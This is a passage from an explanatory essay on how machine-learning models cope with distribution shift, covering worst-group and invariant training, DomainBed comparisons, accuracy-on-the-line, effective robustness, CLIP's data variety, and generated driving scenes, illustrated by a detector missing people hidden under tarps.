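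Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can hide a bad result for one group. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. One is wrong 30% of the time everywhere, while the other is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training chooses the uneven rule because its average error is only 25%. Worst-group training chooses the even one, because it aims to

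minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on group g)

Here g ranges over groups that engineers define in advance, such as "person in the open" and "person under a cover". Adversarial training has the same form, with attacks in place of groups. This helps because a model's error on any mixture of the groups can't exceed its error on the worst one. If the detector missed at most 10% of people in each group, it would miss at most 10% of people in the yard, however many of them were under tarps.

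That guarantee holds only if covered people in the yard resemble those in the training group. The group must also contain enough examples, because a large network can memorise a group of two.

The last method looks for features that stay predictive across environments, such as different yards or hospitals. In invariant risk minimisation, the network computes features φ, and a simple classifier w turns them into an answer. Training aims to

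minimise over φ and w: the sum of the errors in all environments, provided that w is the best classifier for φ in each environment separately

Suppose the "upright" rule is right 99% of the time in one yard and 85% in another, while the "warm" rule is right 90% of the time in both. With equal amounts of data from each yard, ordinary training favors the "upright" rule, which averages 92%. Invariant training is meant to favor the "warm" rule because it is equally reliable in both yards. In a third yard, where many people crawl, the "upright" rule might be right only 40% of the time.

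This works only if the shortcut's reliability varies between the training environments. If nobody crawls in either yard, the "upright" rule can be equally reliable in both, and nothing in the data would lead the method to reject it.

### Special methods against ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for coping with new environments, often tested under different conditions. In a set of tests called DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks in all. Each collection contained images from several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The networks learned from all but one environment and were tested on the one left out.

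Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best special method reached 67.2%, while invariant risk minimisation reached 66.0% and worst-group training 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three ways the researchers tried of choosing each method's settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results they compared it with, which they attribute to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

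One of the collections, made up of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the answer differently in each environment, shows why the special methods are hard to use. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training environments, invariant and ordinary training both scored about 52%. With settings chosen using images from the test environment, invariant training scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Invariant training could find a better rule, but choosing the right settings required data from the new environment, which engineers don't have when they are preparing for an unforeseen situation.

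Later tests have given mixed results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods clearly helped only when a shortcut was extremely strong, and even then they performed poorly. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies in which ordinary training was hard to beat, including one from 2025 in which a better-tuned version of it outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

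*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) found a large advantage for newer methods. The tests used five of the DomainBed collections and started from a network pretrained on 400 million captioned web images. The best single method, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, averaged 78.1%, against 65.5% for ordinary training. An older method that matches features across environments scored only 65.0%, so the 2020 finding still held for it. The researchers used the settings each method's developers recommended, and more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

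### Accuracy on the line

If special methods add little, better ordinary performance might be enough. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on ordinary test images and on images from a shifted distribution. For many kinds of shift, the results fell close to a straight line:

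Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, and a and b depend on the shift. When models were tested on satellite photographs from later years and scored on the world region where they did worst, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between them. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images generally moved it along the line.

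This regularity supports the objection, because whatever improves ordinary accuracy also tends to improve accuracy under shift. But it doesn't imply that the effect of the shift disappears. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, the line gives:

| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Errors under shift for each ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 1.9 |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 2.9 |
| 99.87% | 99.38% | 4.6 |

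From the worst model to the best, the accuracy lost under the shift shrinks from 15 percentage points to half a point, and the error rate on shifted data falls by a factor of 50. But the shift multiplies the best model's errors by a larger factor than the worst model's.

The line is compatible with the finding that 50 ResNet copies performed almost equally on ordinary images but differed on pixelated ones. It describes models with widely different ordinary accuracies, and models with the same ordinary accuracy can still fall above or below it.

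For some shifts, a network's accuracy on ordinary data does not predict its accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Networks with 95% accuracy on ordinary samples scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's samples. The relationship was also weaker for some artificial changes, such as random noise added to every pixel.

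Higher ordinary performance can even go with lower performance under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Researchers who select models by their ordinary scores would then discard the ones that perform best under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this inverse relationship.

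Averages can hide these cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that widely used tests contain coherent subsets of images on which higher ordinary accuracy does not predict higher accuracy under shift. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers found these subsets by training thousands of models and looking for shifted examples that the models with the highest ordinary accuracy tended to get wrong, excluding examples that were simply hard to classify. Images of people under tarps could form such a subset if the networks that are best at finding uncovered people rely most on human outlines.

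*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the linear relationship between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution to the choice of tests. Many popular tests change the images without making any shortcut harmful, so a network that uses shortcuts isn't penalised. This would help explain why ordinary training did so well on DomainBed.

Engineers can partly check whether the line holds without labelling any new images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compared how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on ordinary images and on shifted ones. Across eight datasets, when the networks' accuracies fell close to a line, their agreement rates fell close to nearly the same line. When the accuracies followed a line only loosely, so did the agreement rates. Engineers could therefore use unlabelled footage from the yard to check whether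 accuracy on ordinary images is a useful guide to accuracy there. The footage would give little warning about covered people if they appeared in only a few images.

### Effective robustness and varied pretraining data

A model can do better under shift because it is better at everything or because the shift affects it less than other models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates the two by defining effective robustness as

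ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β is the accuracy under shift that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy achieve. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% under shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. If standard models with those ordinary accuracies score 70% and 80% under shift, the 80% model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the 90% model −4, even though the 90% model is slightly more accurate under shift.

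Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Training against artificial changes, such as blur or noise, rarely helped with natural ones, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Models trained against adversarial attacks did score 6.7 points higher on small changes between video frames than their accuracy on the standard test would predict. But they were still, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than comparable models without this training.

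Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points in effective robustness. Dataset size alone wasn't enough, since another network, trained on 300 million images, scored −0.23 points.

A much larger improvement came in 2021 with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, most earlier models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about 6. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that when accuracy on shifted data is plotted against ordinary accuracy, image-only models and models trained on images and text fall on two separate lines. A model with lower ordinary accuracy can therefore do better on shifted data.

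The improvement could have come from the captions, the number of images or their variety. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the effect of captions in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The text didn't make the network more robust. Earlier experiments had shown that using fewer images from the same source lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that variety was the main cause.

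Further training can erode this advantage. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as researchers adapted a pretrained model to a narrower task. Teterwak and colleagues tested a pretrained network on images it already matched well with their labels, and its score fell from 79.0% to 71.1% after ordinary training on the other environments. Adapting a pretrained network to recordings of one freight yard could likewise weaken its ability to recognise people elsewhere.

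### Checking what the training data left out

CLIP's results on drawings looked like success outside the training distribution, but its web images included many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much this mattered:

1. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous.
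2. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that could sort about 200 million images.
3. They kept only the images that a classifier identified as photographs with high confidence, about 57 million in all.
4. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on these photographs and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions.
5. They also removed misplaced images from the tests, some of which had mixed photographs with renditions.

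| Training set of about 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't close the gap. The researchers expect this to hold for larger sets but haven't tested it.

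An earlier study had removed only near-duplicates of the test images, which left at least 11 million renditions in the training data. The researchers set the stricter filter so that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation sample were real photographs. At that rate, about a million of the 57 million images would not be real photographs. Showing that a kind of situation is absent from web-scale data therefore takes substantial research.

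In the same study, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. If this carries over to the yard, broad pretraining could let engineers photograph fewer covered people, though they would still need to photograph some.

Teterwak and colleagues measured how well the pretrained network already matched each test image with its label, then divided the images into well-matched and poorly matched groups. The best single method scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. Some of this gap arises because the poorly matched images are harder. Even networks trained on images from the test environment scored 91.0% on the well-matched group and 75.8% on the other, a gap about half as large. A poor match also doesn't prove that such images were absent from the training data, since a network can learn badly from images it was trained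 on.

### Generated scenes, written reasoning and humanoid robots

The newest attempts to cover rare driving situations use world models, networks that generate what a scene will look like as a vehicle moves through it. The simulator Waymo introduced in February 2026 produces both camera images and lidar readings. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange other road users or describe a new scene in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

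Waymo's demonstrations of the simulator include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. The announcement gives no figures for how much the simulator improves driving. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road. This doesn't show that the simulator failed, because the car's software may not have trained on such scenes, but Waymo's ability to simulate a flooded street didn't ensure that its cars could handle one.

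Whether these situations were absent also depends on which dataset is meant. Waymo can search its own recordings for elephants, but Genie 3 learned from videos that probably included some. Once the car trains on generated elephants, its training includes them too. To measure the benefit for people under tarps, engineers could train one version of the software with generated examples and one without, then test both with covered mannequins on a closed track. To test for success on something absent from training, they would also have to remove covered people from the other training data.

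Generated training images would have to show realistic signs of a person, such as the way cloth moves over a crawling body. Training on simulated blankets improved the detection of body joints under real blankets by only 2.3 points. Engineers would also have to think of including a person under a tarp in the images they request.

Another approach is to have the software reason about scenes that nobody anticipated. Ed Olson, the head of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, argues in Tech Brew that collecting every odd case can't work because new ones keep appearing, such as someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A 16-year-old who has just learned to drive can work out what to do in many new situations, and Olson expects software that understands how people behave to need much less data too. Olson sells such technology, and the article gives no measurements to support the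 prediction.

Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, released in early 2026, is a driving model with 10 billion parameters. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* reports that it is designed to handle new situations by reasoning through them and displaying the steps. A sensible explanation of one odd scene would not show that the model handles new scenes reliably. The written steps also may not determine how it steers. In a related failure, the robot controller π0.5 had information about where a moved object was but usually reached for the old place. A useful test would count Alpamayo 1's collisions with and without written reasoning on scenes that researchers had removed from its training data.

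General-purpose language models can also control robots, but in Anthropic's experiments they mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the robot, and at the time they couldn't control a humanoid robot without one. With this setup, the language model might recognise that a tarp could hide someone, but the trained controller would still have to cope with unfamiliar ground or loads.

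Anthropic also found that newer models were substantially better at adjusting their strategies and turning images into suitable actions. But success at a task doesn't show how different the task was from the training data. Outsiders usually can't search that data, so the strongest available evidence would come from tasks invented after training ended.

### Whether scale shrinks the gap or moves it

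People who expect scale to solve most of the problem have considerable evidence. More varied data made CLIP much more robust, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) cites a 2021 result that human-level robustness is possible with enough data. Robots have also improved faster than some specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer admits that he badly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Tasks such as inserting a key needed only more demonstrations. Those robots had practised the tasks themselves, but people who favour scaling expect each new demonstration to bring another situation inside the training distribution, until those left outside are too rare to matter much.

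The opposing view is that the failures move to rarer situations. As the number of photographs grew, CLIP's relative loss on drawings stayed about the same, and the best method of 2024 still did much worse on images that the model had learned poorly in pretraining. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen disputes the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use. On this view, fewer failures are welcome, but the remaining ones will be harder to foresee and may include some of the most harmful.

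Both views could be right about different systems, and an average score can't distinguish them. Take the detector that misses 1% of uncovered people and 70% of covered ones, and suppose that larger models improve it in one of two ways:

| Detector | Miss rate in the recordings | Miss rate in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Ten times fewer misses of covered people only | 1.0% | 2.2% |
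| Ten times fewer misses of uncovered people only | 0.17% | 14.1% |

The improvement looks far better on the ordinary test than in the yard, where it barely helps. Billions of web images probably include some people under tarps or blankets, so for a model pretrained on them, a person under a tarp may be a rare case rather than a new kind of case. Engineers would still have to test the model separately on covered people to find out whether it had learned enough from those images.
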